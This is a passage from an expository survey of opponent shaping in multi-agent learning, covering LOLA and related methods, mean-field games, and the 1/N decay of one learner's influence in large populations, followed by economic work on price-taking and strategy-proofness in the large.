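# Learning awareness in very large populations of agents: who can still influence whom

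## Mean-field games, learning agents and opponent shaping

Multi-agent learning is the study of agents that improve their behaviour from experience while other agents around them do the same. The simplest such agent, called a naive learner, improves its own payoff and treats the others' behaviour as fixed. A learning-aware agent takes into account that the others are learning too. Using that knowledge to influence what they learn is called opponent shaping, where "opponent" means any other agent, even an ally.

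Mean-field theory deals with populations so large that no individual affects the whole. Researchers use it to study traffic, crowds, energy markets and epidemics. The idea comes from statistical physics, where the many separate forces on a particle are replaced by their overall effect. In a population of agents, the mean field is the distribution of states, actions or policies, and often only its average matters.

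Opponent shaping requires an agent whose behavior changes what others learn, but a mean-field model assumes that no single agent's behavior has any effect that others can notice. So either learning awareness is pointless in a very large population, or influence comes from something other than an ordinary individual agent.

### The mean-field game

*Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) credits mean-field game theory to Lasry and Lions and to Huang, Caines and Malhamé, who published in 2006 and 2007. The theory rests on two assumptions, which *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2025) calls homogeneity and anonymity. Homogeneity means all players have the same payoff function and dynamics. Anonymity means each player responds only to the distribution of the other players.

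Take the simplest case, in which everybody acts once. A player who picks action a receives r(a, ξ), where ξ is the distribution of actions in the population. Since the players are all alike, it is enough to study one of them, the representative agent. If this agent uses a strategy π, possibly a random one, its expected payoff J(π; ξ) is the average of r(a, ξ) over the actions that π produces. A best response to ξ is any π that makes J(π; ξ) as large as possible while ξ stays put. An equilibrium is then a pair of a strategy and a distribution that meets two conditions:

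- Optimality: the strategy is a best response to the distribution.
- Consistency: the distribution is the one that arises when everybody uses the strategy.

The consistency condition makes an equilibrium a fixed point, where the crowd that the agent expects is the crowd that agents like it create. Without this condition, a best response to any imaginary crowd would qualify. The agent first optimises while holding ξ constant, and only then is ξ checked against the crowd that results. The agent therefore never considers how its own actions might change ξ. Such a player, whose own choice has no effect on the mean field, is an infinitesimal agent.

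Laurière and colleagues give a mean-field version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by defecting, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Let p be the share of the population that cooperates. A cooperator receives 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 and a defector receives 4p. Defecting therefore yields 1 more whatever p is, so it is the best response. In equilibrium, p must match the players' best responses, so p = 0 and everyone receives 0, although universal cooperation would have given everyone 3.

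Most applications add time. Each agent has a state, such as its position in a building, and the mean field becomes a sequence of distributions, one for each moment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, explains that each agent then solves its own decision problem instead of playing a game with many opponents, and that the problem's rewards and transitions change with the mean field. For example, a pedestrian chooses a route given a forecast of where the crowds will be, and in equilibrium everyone's routes produce the forecast crowds. The policy can usually ignore the current mean field, since an agent with a correct forecast already knows it. Policies that do take the mean field as an input, and the "master equation" behind them, belong with the agents that anticipate the crowd.

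Real populations are finite, so the mean-field model is useful only if it approximates a game with N players. Under suitable conditions on the payoffs and dynamics, it does so in two senses. First, if all N players use the mean-field equilibrium strategy, none of them can gain more than a small amount ε(N) by switching to another strategy, and ε(N) goes to zero as N grows. This is called an ε-Nash equilibrium, whereas in an exact Nash equilibrium no player can gain anything by switching alone. Second, the exact equilibria of the N-player games converge to the mean-field equilibrium, which Laurière describes as the harder result. The ε(N) guarantee assumes that all the other players keep their strategies, so it leaves open what happens when a player deviates in order to change what the others learn next.

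### Planners and neighbours

Two other bodies of work carry the words "mean field", and it is easy to confuse them with mean-field games.

In mean-field control, one planner chooses the behaviour of the whole population. The planner might be a designer programming a fleet of robots, or a fiction that stands for agents who have agreed to act in their common interest. The payoff function is the same as in the game, but the mean field changes when the planner changes the policy π, so the planner maximises J(π; ξ) with ξ equal to the mean field that π generates. In the prisoner's dilemma above, average payoff is 3p, so the planner picks p = 1. Laurière and colleagues measure the gap between the two solutions with the price of anarchy, which is the best average payoff a planner could reach divided by the average payoff in the worst equilibrium. For this dilemma the ratio is 3 divided by 0, which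 shows that equilibria among infinitesimal agents can be arbitrarily bad.

*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) introduced mean-field reinforcement learning, a computational shortcut for populations that are large but finite. A reinforcement learner commonly keeps a Q-function, an estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each state. With N agents, the Q-function has to cover every combination of N actions, which soon becomes impractical as N grows. Yang and colleagues first replace it with an average of pairwise terms, one for each neighbour of the agent. They then write each neighbour's action as the neighbours' mean action plus a deviation, and expand the pairwise terms around that mean. The deviations sum to zero, so the first-order terms drop out. They bound the second-order remainder and then neglect it. The resulting Q-function depends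 only on the state, the agent's own action and the mean action of its neighbours. Agents act on these estimates, their actions produce new means, and the cycle repeats.

An agent in this scheme has a small but not infinitesimal influence. In Yang and colleagues' toy example, nine agents sit on a three-by-three grid with four neighbours each, and an agent that switches from "down" to "up" shifts the mean action that each neighbour sees by a quarter. The learners don't use this influence, because each takes the mean action as given. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes a further difference, that the mean-field term here covers only actions and not the distribution of states. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still starts from the same approximation. Yang and colleagues' convergence proof is weaker support for the method than it may seem,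 because it requires every intermediate game to have an equilibrium that is either best for everyone or a saddle point. They concede that this is a strong constraint, though in their experiments learning appeared to converge without it.

### How populations learn

An equilibrium is a resting point, but that doesn't explain how a population would get there. The obvious procedure is to compute a best response to the current mean field, have everybody adopt it, compute the new mean field, and repeat. This works when each round shrinks the distance between any two starting mean fields, a property called contraction. Laurière and colleagues report that many games lack this property, and that the procedure then tends to oscillate. For example, everybody goes to the empty beach, finds it full, and goes back.

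The standard remedies slow the process down. In fictitious play, agents respond to the average of all the mean fields so far instead of the latest one. After round ℓ, the average gives weight ℓ/(ℓ+1) to its old value and 1/(ℓ+1) to the new observation, so a single unusual round has less effect as rounds accumulate. Online mirror descent smooths the policy instead. Each agent adds up its Q-values over the rounds and chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with the totals, so its behaviour shifts gradually towards actions that have done well. Proofs that these methods reach an equilibrium often rely on the Lasry-Lions condition, which says roughly that players prefer to avoid a crowd.

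Regret offers a more general way to describe a competent learner. Suppose an agent has played x_t in each of T rounds against mean fields m_t. Its regret is the payoff that the best single fixed policy would have earned against the same sequence of mean fields, minus what the agent earned. A no-regret learner's regret per round goes to zero as T grows, so its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Many different algorithms have this property, which makes it a convenient assumption about agents whose inner workings are unknown. No-regret play need not converge to a Nash equilibrium. In general it leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium, a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would do better by committing in advance to one policy and ignoring all coordination.

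The hindsight comparison replays the recorded m_t, so it leaves out how the others would have behaved had the agent itself behaved differently. This makes no difference for an infinitesimal agent, because the others would have behaved the same. In a two-player game, however, a player may lose a good deal by ignoring how the other would have responded.

### Shaping an opponent

The method that put opponent shaping on the map is LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let two players have policies with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs, each of which depends on both sets of parameters. Write ∇₁ for the gradient with respect to θ₁ and ∇₂ for the gradient with respect to θ₂. A naive learner in the position of player 1 climbs its own payoff with step size δ:

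θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

A LOLA learner looks one step ahead. It supposes that player 2 is about to take a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where η is player 2's learning rate, and it tries to improve V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after that step. For a small step this is roughly V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. Player 1 can now differentiate through player 2's step, since Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, and this gives the LOLA update:

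θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The middle term is the naive step again, and everything after it is the shaping term, which has two factors besides the step sizes. ∇₂V₁ is player 1's stake, or how much its payoff changes when player 2's policy changes. ∇₁∇₂V₂ is player 1's leverage, or how much a change in its own policy changes the direction in which player 2 learns. If either factor is zero, there is no point in shaping.

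Foerster and colleagues deliberately omit one term of the full derivative, which comes from evaluating player 1's own gradient at the point player 2 is about to reach. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes anticipating an opponent's step from shaping it, and the omitted term is the anticipation. Anticipation requires a decent forecast but no influence over the opponent, so it still works in some settings where shaping does not.

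Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners mostly ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. They played tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move, 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for naive pairs. When a LOLA learner was matched with a naive one, it received −1.28 and its opponent −1.54. Both did better than the −1.99 that two naive learners received in the same comparison, so here the shaped player also gained from the shaping, though less than the shaper.

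These results depend on generous assumptions. The learner can see its opponent's parameters. When it had to infer them from behaviour in a harder game about collecting coins, cooperation fell, and agents took coins of their own colour about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent with full access. LOLA also assumes that the opponent is naive. *COLA* (2022) objects that two LOLA learners are therefore wrong about each other, and calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. The shaping term can also push the players away from a stable resting point. Foerster and colleagues note that the derivation holds for any number of agents, but all their experiments have only two.

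Later methods do without the explicit derivatives. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, describe two of them, M-FOS (2022) and Shaper (2024). Both treat shaping as an ordinary learning problem one level up. An episode for the shaper spans many games, the opponent updates its policy between games, and the shaper learns by trial and error how to act so that the opponent's learning benefits the shaper. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, derive an unbiased gradient for this problem that needs no access to the opponent's policy or learning rule. If the opponent learns from a batch of B games at once, a single action changes its update only by an amount of order 1/B, so the signal disappears for large batches unless the shaper adds up its effects over the whole batch. This is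 a small-scale version of the mean-field difficulty. Garcia Segura and colleagues applied trial-and-error shaping to language models, again in two-player games, with the small open model gemma-2-2b-it as both players. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners fell into mutual defection, whereas a shaper could lead a naive opponent into a position that the shaper could exploit. In games that reward coordination, the shaper steered both players to better outcomes.

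### Effort in a large population

A single example will serve from here on. It is an illustration made for this text, and far simpler than anything one would want to apply. Agent i picks an effort x_i between 0 and 1 and receives

a·x_i·m + b·m − c·x_i²/2

where m is the average effort in the population, a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 1. One can think of contributors to a shared software project. Work is more rewarding when others work too (the term with a), everyone benefits from the project's general state of repair whether or not they helped (b), and effort is costly at an increasing rate (c).

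Suppose first that the agents are infinitesimal and naive. Each takes m as given, so the slope of its payoff in its own effort is 0.4m − x_i, and its best response is x_i = 0.4m. The average of these responses must equal m, so the only equilibrium is m = 0, where everybody's payoff is also 0. If everybody starts at full effort and responds to the previous round, average effort runs 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.064, falling towards 0. If the agents instead take small gradient steps of size δ, each step multiplies m by 1 − 0.6δ. Fictitious play also converges to 0, but more slowly. The Lasry–Lions condition cannot be used to prove uniqueness or convergence here, because it requires agents to avoid the crowd and these agents work harder when others do. The dynamics converge because each agent's best response is only 40 per cent of average effort.

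More sophisticated learners do no better so long as they have no regret. An agent that never made any effort would have avoided a loss of x_i²/2 in each round and given up a gain of 0.4·x_i·m. The average of x_i² over the population is at least m², so the average agent's regret relative to making no effort is at least 0.1m² per round. This regret can vanish in the long run only if effort does.

If a planner sets one effort level x for everybody, then x_i = m = x and the payoff is 0.4x² + 0.2x − 0.5x², or 0.2x − 0.1x². This rises until x = 1, where it equals 0.1. The two benchmarks are therefore effort 0 with payoff 0 for infinitesimal naive learners, and effort 1 with payoff 0.1 for the planner. They differ because of the parameter b, which measures what an agent's effort does for everybody through m and is absent from the slope that an infinitesimal agent follows.

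The same game shows how good the approximation is for finite N. If everyone makes zero effort, a single agent can gain at most 0.02/(N(N − 0.8)) by changing its effort, because its own effort now counts towards m. This bound is about 0.0002 with ten agents and 0.000002 with a hundred, so zero effort is very nearly an equilibrium even in small populations.

With two agents, by contrast, each contributes half of the average, and naive learning settles at an effort of 0.25 and a payoff of about 0.044. Agent 1's stake in the other's effort is 0.2x₁ + 0.1, and its leverage over the other's gradient is 0.2. Since these are positive, the shaping term raises effort when both agents use LOLA. With η = 1, they settle at an effort of one third and a payoff of about 0.056. This is still well short of the planner's result, but it improves on naive learning without a contract or an authority. As N grows,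 stake and leverage shrink.

What becomes of influence after that? Five answers are available. They come from largely separate literatures whose authors seldom argue with one another:

1. Influence vanishes, as the classical theory of mean-field games and of large markets would have it, and an agent loses next to nothing by treating the crowd as given.
2. Agents can still anticipate the crowd, and work on policies that take the current mean field as an input shows how they can profit from knowing where a population is heading without being able to move it.
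3. Influence passes to blocs, sets of agents that act on one policy and together form a non-zero share of the population, which the theory of major players treats as single large participants.
4. Influence passes to those who set payments and signals, the position that research on incentives and information design gives to a platform, a regulator or anyone else who can change what the whole population earns or sees.
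5. Influence passes to norms, since in the theory of repeated games a rule that makes others respond to what a particular agent did can restore consequences that the average has washed out.

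## Why one learner's power to shape others shrinks with numbers

When agents affect one another only through an average, a short proof shows that one learner's influence vanishes as the population grows. For each other agent, LOLA's shaping term multiplies two factors: how much that agent's behavior affects the learner's return, and how much the learner can change that agent's update. Averaging divides both factors by the population size N, so their product shrinks as 1/N². Summing over the other N − 1 agents offsets only one of those divisions, so the whole term shrinks roughly as 1/N.

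### The derivation

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, write out LOLA for any number of players. If all the others learn at rate η, agent i's shaping term, in the notation used above, is

η Σ_{j≠i} (∇_jV_i)ᵀ ∇_i∇_jV_j

which is a sum of N − 1 products, each a stake in agent j's policy times a leverage over agent j's learning.

Let each policy be a single number x_i, and let payoffs have the form V_i = f(x_i, m), where m is the average of all N numbers. Raising x_j by one unit raises m by 1/N, so agent i's stake in agent j is f_m/N, where f_m is the slope of the payoff in m. Agent i can change agent j's gradient only by moving m, so its leverage is f_xm/N plus a remainder of order 1/N², where f_xm measures how much m changes the return on an agent's own action. The shaping term adds up the product of stake and leverage over the other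 N − 1 agents. If the slopes stay bounded as N grows, each product is of order 1/N², so the shaping term is at most a constant times 1/N.

In the effort game f_m is a·x_i + b and the leverage is exactly a/N, which gives a shaping term of

η·a·(a·x_i + b)·(N − 1)/N²

In the table, η = 0.1 and everybody starts at full effort. It compares the shaping term with the slope a naive agent follows and with the anticipation term that Foerster and colleagues left out of their rule.

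| Number of agents | Naive slope | Shaping term | Anticipation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.006 | −0.006 |
| 10 | −0.54 | 0.00216 | −0.01944 |
| 1,000 | −0.5994 | 0.000024 | −0.02395 |

The shaping term is 2 per cent of the naive slope with two agents, 0.4 per cent with ten, and 0.004 per cent with a thousand.

The anticipation term grows instead. It captures how the others' next steps will change the return on agent i's own effort, whoever causes those steps. Each step is of ordinary size, so the combined effect of N − 1 steps on the average does not shrink as N grows. Since everybody at full effort is about to cut back, anticipation lowers effort here while shaping raises it. With two agents the two corrections happen to cancel, and with a thousand anticipation makes up almost all of the correction.

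Letcher and colleagues use the name LookAhead for a learner that anticipates the others' steps without trying to shape them. As N grows, a LOLA learner that keeps both the anticipation and shaping terms becomes a LookAhead learner, and one that follows Foerster and colleagues' original rule becomes a naive learner. Results from the two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma suggest that cooperation suffers in both cases. In Letcher and colleagues' experiments on that game, LOLA mostly ended in tit-for-tat, whereas LookAhead mostly defected.

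If all agents use the original LOLA rule with η = 1, ten of them settle at an effort of about 0.050, compared with 0.036 for naive learners. A thousand agents settle at about 0.00047, compared with 0.00033. Shaping still adds about 40 per cent, but effort is close to zero in the larger population either way, because an agent's incentive to work for its own share of the common benefit also falls as 1/N.

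The harm that shapers do to each other also shrinks as the population grows, for the same reason. Letcher and colleagues built a game in which two LOLA learners pedal a tandem, facing opposite ways, and both push too hard because each expects the other to give way. Their losses averaged 4/9, compared with 0 under a stabilised version of the rule. *COLA* criticises the mistake of treating another shaper as a naive learner. In a large anonymous population, this mistake does little harm because it concerns a response of order 1/N.

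### What the derivation assumes

One agent's power to shape others shrinks with the size of the population only if payoffs depend on an average over the whole population. If a million agents work in separate teams of five, and only the team's average effort matters to each of them, then the relevant N is 5 and the shaping term is 0.00384. Agents in large systems made of small groups therefore still have ample scope to shape each other. The same is true when payoffs depend on the others' total effort instead of their average, because one agent's effect on another then need not shrink as the population grows.

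Anonymity keeps the leverage small because agent j responds only to m, and agent i is a small part of m. If agent j could see and respond to what agent i in particular had done, the leverage could stay large in a population of any size. Norms rely on this kind of response to individuals. The derivation also treats the agents as separate learners, whereas a set of identical copies moves m by its whole share of the population (see "Blocs of identical copies as large players").

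How fast this power shrinks also depends on whether payoffs are smooth. Suppose that everybody receives a benefit only if more than half of the population cooperates. With 1,000 others who each cooperate with probability one half, a single agent is decisive with probability about 0.025, or 25 times what a 1/N rule would give. Near such a threshold, the stake falls as 1/√N and the leverage at least as fast as 1/N, so the whole shaping term can fall as slowly as 1/√N. This exception is narrow, because the chance of being decisive is negligible once the cooperating share lies clearly on one side of the threshold.

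*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) calls methods like LOLA myopic because they look only one learning step ahead. Looking further ahead can increase an agent's indirect influence, but that influence is still proportional to 1/N. In the effort game, suppose an agent permanently raises its effort by one unit. The others' response adds about 0.04/N to the average after one round of learning at η = 0.1, and about 0.67/N once they settle, which is some 17 times larger. The long-run figure is a/(1 − a) divided by N, which becomes very large as a approaches 1. The section "When a small minority can still move a large population" covers that case.

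Finally, the shaper is selfish. One more unit of effort from agent i moves each of the N − 1 others by about 1/N, so its total effect on them does not shrink as N grows, but agent i receives very little of the benefit. An agent that cared about the sum of all payoffs would keep a shaping term of constant size, though it would still move the average by only 1/N. This matters for interpreting some of the experiments.

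### Experiments with three to five players

Most experiments on shaping have one shaper and one opponent. The many-player work builds on SHAPER, a recurrent neural network whose memory carries over from one game to the next while the opponent learns. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a single naive co-player in a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma. SHAPER earned 22.4 per episode and its co-player 21.5, whereas naive learners in SHAPER's place earned less than 7.

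Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, added players. They placed one shaping agent among naive learners in groups of three, four and five, and they repeated each condition with five random seeds. The shaper was either SHAPER or LOLA. An episode consisted of 100 rounds in which each player cooperated or defected. The naive learners updated after every episode, and SHAPER only after a trial of 1,000 episodes. There were four games:

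- In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always pays 1 more than cooperating, and each cooperating co-player adds 2 to a player's payoff.
- In Snowdrift, whoever shovels shares a fixed cost, and everybody benefits if at least one player shovels.
- In the Tragedy of the Commons, everybody receives a benefit of 5 if enough players pay a cost of 3.
- In the Stag Hunt, the hunt succeeds only if enough players join, and the hunters bear the cost of a catch that everybody shares.

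With three players, SHAPER exploited its co-players in every game. With more players its success varied, and it had particular trouble in the Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons, where cooperation pays only if a majority joins in. As the number of players rose, SHAPER and LOLA both lost their advantage over naive learning in group welfare. In their abstract, Souly and colleagues credit "model-based" methods, which include LOLA, but in their results the model-free SHAPER did better than LOLA in most games.

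The trend agrees with the derivation, but the results are a weak test of the predicted rate, because they cover only three to five players and none of the four games quite satisfies the assumptions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperating co-player is worth 2 points however many players there are, so the shaper's stake in each of them does not shrink. Two of the other games have thresholds that do not change in step with the number of players. The Tragedy of the Commons, for example, requires three cooperators with either four or five players. Players who choose at random reach that threshold 31 per cent of the time with four players and 50 per cent with five, so the larger game is easier in this respect.

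Something besides a shrinking stake must therefore contribute to the decline. One candidate is that shaping becomes harder to learn. A shaper that learns by trial and error has to separate its own effect on the others from everything else that changes its payoff, and each additional learner adds variation. This would get much worse in a true mean-field setting, where an agent would have to detect an effect of size 1/N. Against noise of a fixed size, that takes a number of trials that grows as N², so going from ten agents to a thousand would multiply the number of trials by 10,000. Shaping by trial and error could thus become impractical well before the influence itself became negligible.

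Souly and colleagues also varied the number of shapers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group did best when about a third of its members were shapers. When shapers became the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that overall welfare fell. In Snowdrift, more shapers raised welfare, because one player is enough to clear the snow and the shapers could leave the job to a naive learner. In the two majority games, extra shapers did not help. Two shapers coordinated in a three-player game, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but larger groups failed to coordinate.

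The training procedure kept or discarded these shapers in whole groups, so each one evolved alongside fixed partners. That should make coordination easier than it would be among shapers that had not evolved together, but it still broke down with four or five players. Adding more learning-aware agents is apparently not a simple way to make up for the influence each one loses.

### Ten agents that align their advantages

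More recent work reports success with somewhat larger groups, using a cheaper way of shaping. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, start from the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning that measures how much better an action is than the agent's average in the same situation. Their rule replaces agent i's advantage A_i with

A_i + βγ Σ_{j≠i} (past advantages of i) · A_j

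where γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the correction, and the past advantages enter as a discounted sum. If things have gone well for agent i so far, the rule makes actions that benefit the others more likely. If they have gone badly, it makes those actions less likely. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma this produces something close to tit-for-tat, and the same paper proves that the LOLA update can be written in a similar form.

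Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. The standard version, with five companies and three investors, was barely a social dilemma, so the researchers made climate risk 70 times more responsive to spending, which put private and common interests clearly in conflict. In the modified version, agents using Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners and reached the same final climate risk while spending less on mitigation. Their performance held up as the number of agents rose to ten. Ordinary learners rewarded with the sum of everybody's payoffs failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and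 two investors.

The conflict with the 1/N argument is only apparent, because the simulation had no lone shaper and every agent used the rule. All companies shared one set of parameters and all investors shared another, so each update changed the behaviour of a whole class of players. The simulation therefore showed that two blocs maintained their performance as the number of agents grew.

The rule also has a side effect separate from influence. During training, an agent's estimate of its own prospects lags behind its improving policy, so its advantages are positive on average. The discounted sum of past advantages then acts as a positive weight on everyone else's advantages, and the agent behaves as if it partly cared about their payoffs. Duque and colleagues attribute part of the method's success to this early cooperative bias, which fades as the estimates catch up. Concern for others'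 payoffs survives in large populations, as the effort game showed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because agents rewarded directly with the summed payoffs did worse. The shared parameters and the fading of the bias later in training may also have helped. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

Research on shaping with language models has mostly studied pairs of agents, as in the games that Garcia Segura and colleagues used. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models in social dilemmas, using an update rule for one agent and one opponent.

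### Fifty agents and the mean action

An older experiment comes closest to combining shaping with a mean field. In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kim, Riemer and colleagues tried to correct the short-sightedness of earlier shaping methods. Their method, FURTHER, learns a model of how the other agents update their policies and then maximises the agent's average reward over an unlimited future. Rewards that arrive after the agents have settled therefore matter most, and losses along the way hardly count.

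A two-player example shows how an agent can benefit from influencing another's learning. Two agents want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. Each receives 2 if both go to its favourite, 1 if both go to the other's, and nothing if they split up. The opponent is a simple learner that starts out preferring its own favourite. A FURTHER agent keeps going to the concert it prefers, earning nothing for a while, until the opponent's estimates change and it switches to that concert. LILI, a method that also models the other's learning but discounts later rewards, often settles for the opponent's favourite.

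Kim and colleagues built FURTHER-MF for larger populations. Each agent predicts the mean action of its neighbours and a summary of their strategies instead of modelling every neighbour separately. In a battle on a grid between two teams of 25, the team using FURTHER-MF did better than the team using a mean-field version of LILI. All fifty agents learned separately, without shared parameters.

It is hard to say how much of this advantage came from influence. Both teams modelled how the others learn, but they weighed the future differently. An agent that gives more weight to distant rewards may fight better simply by planning further ahead within the battle. A FURTHER-MF agent might also gain from a good forecast of its neighbours' mean action without changing what they learn. Kim and colleagues included MASAC, the baseline that ignores the others' learning, in the smaller contests but not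 in the reported team battle. They also did not vary the size of the teams in that battle, so there is no curve to compare with 1/N.

We could infer little about an infinitesimal agent even from clear proof of influence in this battle. Each agent interacts with its neighbours, and one member of a small neighbourhood can noticeably shift its mean, as in Yang and colleagues' grid. The members of a team also pursue related goals with the same method, so if they changed how the enemy learned, the change may have been the combined effect of 25 agents.

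No preprint on the subject appears to study opponent shaping in a true mean-field limit. A finite version would be fairly simple to run, using a game with averaged payoffs, one independent shaper, and populations ranging from two to several hundred. The most important comparison would be between the shaper and a learner that has the same forecasts and horizon but treats the others' updates as independent of its own behaviour. Any gap between the two would measure influence, and the derivation implies that it should shrink in proportion to 1/N.

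## When manipulation stops paying in large markets and games

Economists studied a similar problem long before opponent shaping. A trader who misstates what it wants can shift the price at which everybody trades, but this is usually unprofitable among thousands of traders, for much the same reason that the shaping term shrinks. The economic results go beyond the derivation for LOLA by showing how much depends on uncertainty about what the others will do. They also distinguish the gains from influencing the other agents, which shrink as the population grows, from the gains that require only a good forecast of their behavior, which may persist.

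### Price-taking in exchange economies

In an exchange economy, agents own goods and trade them at prices that balance supply and demand. The standard theory assumes that all agents are price-takers, meaning they treat prices as given. But an agent that understates its interest in trading makes its own goods scarcer and so gets a better price for them.

Roberts and Postlewaite (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, studied how the incentive to behave strategically changes as an economy grows. Cole and Tao (2018) explain in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* that the 1976 model is a replica economy, which contains n copies of each agent in a base economy, and that the gain from strategic behaviour goes to zero as n rises.

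A made-up example shows how quickly the gain from manipulation shrinks as a market grows. In this market, n agents own one unit of wine each, n others own one unit of cloth each, and everyone's satisfaction is the square root of wine times cloth. If all are honest, each agent trades half of its good, ends with half a unit of each, and has a satisfaction of 0.5. If one wine owner instead pretends to care less about cloth and offers less wine, its best lie raises its satisfaction by 3.5 per cent with two agents on each side, 0.13 per cent with ten, and about 0.001 per cent with a hundred. The gain falls as 1/n² because the effect on the price and the amount worth withholding both shrink as 1/n. In the effort game, the gain from deviating from zero effort falls at the same rate.

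Roberts and Postlewaite required honesty to be nearly optimal only where equilibrium prices vary continuously with agents' reports. Much of the later work deals with cases where prices jump.

### Strategy-proofness in the large

A mechanism, in economics, is a rule that turns people's reports into an allocation, often with payments. It is strategy-proof if honesty is the best policy for every participant, in a market of any size, whatever the others report. This is so demanding that one profitable lie in one unlikely configuration is enough to violate it. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, proposed a weaker standard. Let t be an agent's true type, meaning its preferences, and t′ any other type it might claim to have. Suppose that each of the other n − 1 agents draws its report independently from a distribution m, and write φⁿ(t, m) for the lottery over outcomes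 that an agent reporting t then faces. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every m that gives each possible report some probability and for every ε > 0, all sufficiently large markets satisfy

u_t[φⁿ(t, m)] ≥ u_t[φⁿ(t′, m)] − ε

where u_t is the agent's true utility. In words, no lie gains more than ε once the market is large enough.

The agent in this definition may have beliefs, possibly wrong, about how reports are distributed, but it doesn't know the exact reports. This matters because, however large n is, there may be some exact set of reports for which a single agent's report changes the outcome. An agent that knows only the distribution can't tell when it faces such a set, and the chance that it does vanishes as n grows. Since the inequality must hold for every such m, honesty remains nearly optimal even for an agent with mistaken beliefs. The more familiar Bayesian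 standard requires honesty to be optimal only against the one distribution that arises in equilibrium, which every agent has to know.

Two ways of selling government bonds illustrate the difference between lies that stop paying and lies that don't. Suppose 10,000 bidders compete for 12,000 bonds. Each wants up to two, and a bond is worth $40, $60, $80 or $100 to a bidder with equal probability. Bids are in whole dollars, and a sprinkling of other bids makes every report possible without affecting the totals. If everybody else is honest, bidders offering $80 or more want about 10,000 bonds and those offering $60 or more want about 15,000, so the market clears at $60. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay that price. In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays its own bid. A bidder with a value of $100 per bond then faces these profits on two bonds:

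| Bid per bond | Uniform price | Pay-as-bid |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (honest) | $80 | $0 |
| $61 | $80 | $78 |

Under the uniform price, the bidder could gain only by moving the price, and two bonds are far too few to close a gap of 2,000 or 3,000. Under pay-as-bid, shading the bid gains $78, and it would still gain $78 with a million bidders and proportionally more bonds, because the bidder only needs to know roughly where the price will be and doesn't have to influence anybody.

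Azevedo and Budish split the gain from any lie into two parts. The first is the advantage of receiving what another type receives, with the overall distribution of reports held fixed. The second comes from changing that distribution, and it always becomes negligible as the number of participants n grows, shrinking at a rate of about 1/√n. The first part can't be positive if the mechanism is envy-free, meaning that no participant prefers another's outcome to its own, so every envy-free mechanism is strategy-proof in the large. The uniform-price auction is envy-free, but the pay-as-bid auction isn't, because an honest bidder with a value of $100 envies anybody who wins at $61. In the learning problem, the first part corresponds to the anticipation term, which persisted as the population grew, and the second to the shaping term, which faded.

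Evidence from the field fits this division fairly well. Azevedo and Budish cite studies that found considerable shading in pay-as-bid auctions of government securities, but negligible shading in uniform-price auctions with as few as 13 bidders. They also discuss the Boston mechanism for assigning children to schools, which still rewards strategic reporting in large markets. Some parents rank a relatively unpopular school high to be safe, while less sophisticated parents waste their top places on schools their children can't get into. When the Wharton School adopted a course-allocation mechanism that is strategy-proof in the large, it told its 1,600 students to take the clearing prices as given and report their true preferences. However, how honestly people report is imperfect evidence of their incentives, because surveys find that some medical graduates misreport their preferences even in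 the American residency match, where honesty is their dominant strategy.

A designer can often remove the reward for forecasting. Azevedo and Budish construct a mechanism that collects preferences, estimates their distribution from the reports, and plays the equilibrium strategy for each participant. In the bond sale, the mechanism would shade the bids on the bidders' behalf. In large markets, this produces nearly the same outcome that sophisticated bidders would have reached, provided the outcome changes smoothly with beliefs.

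### Pivotal players and robust equilibria

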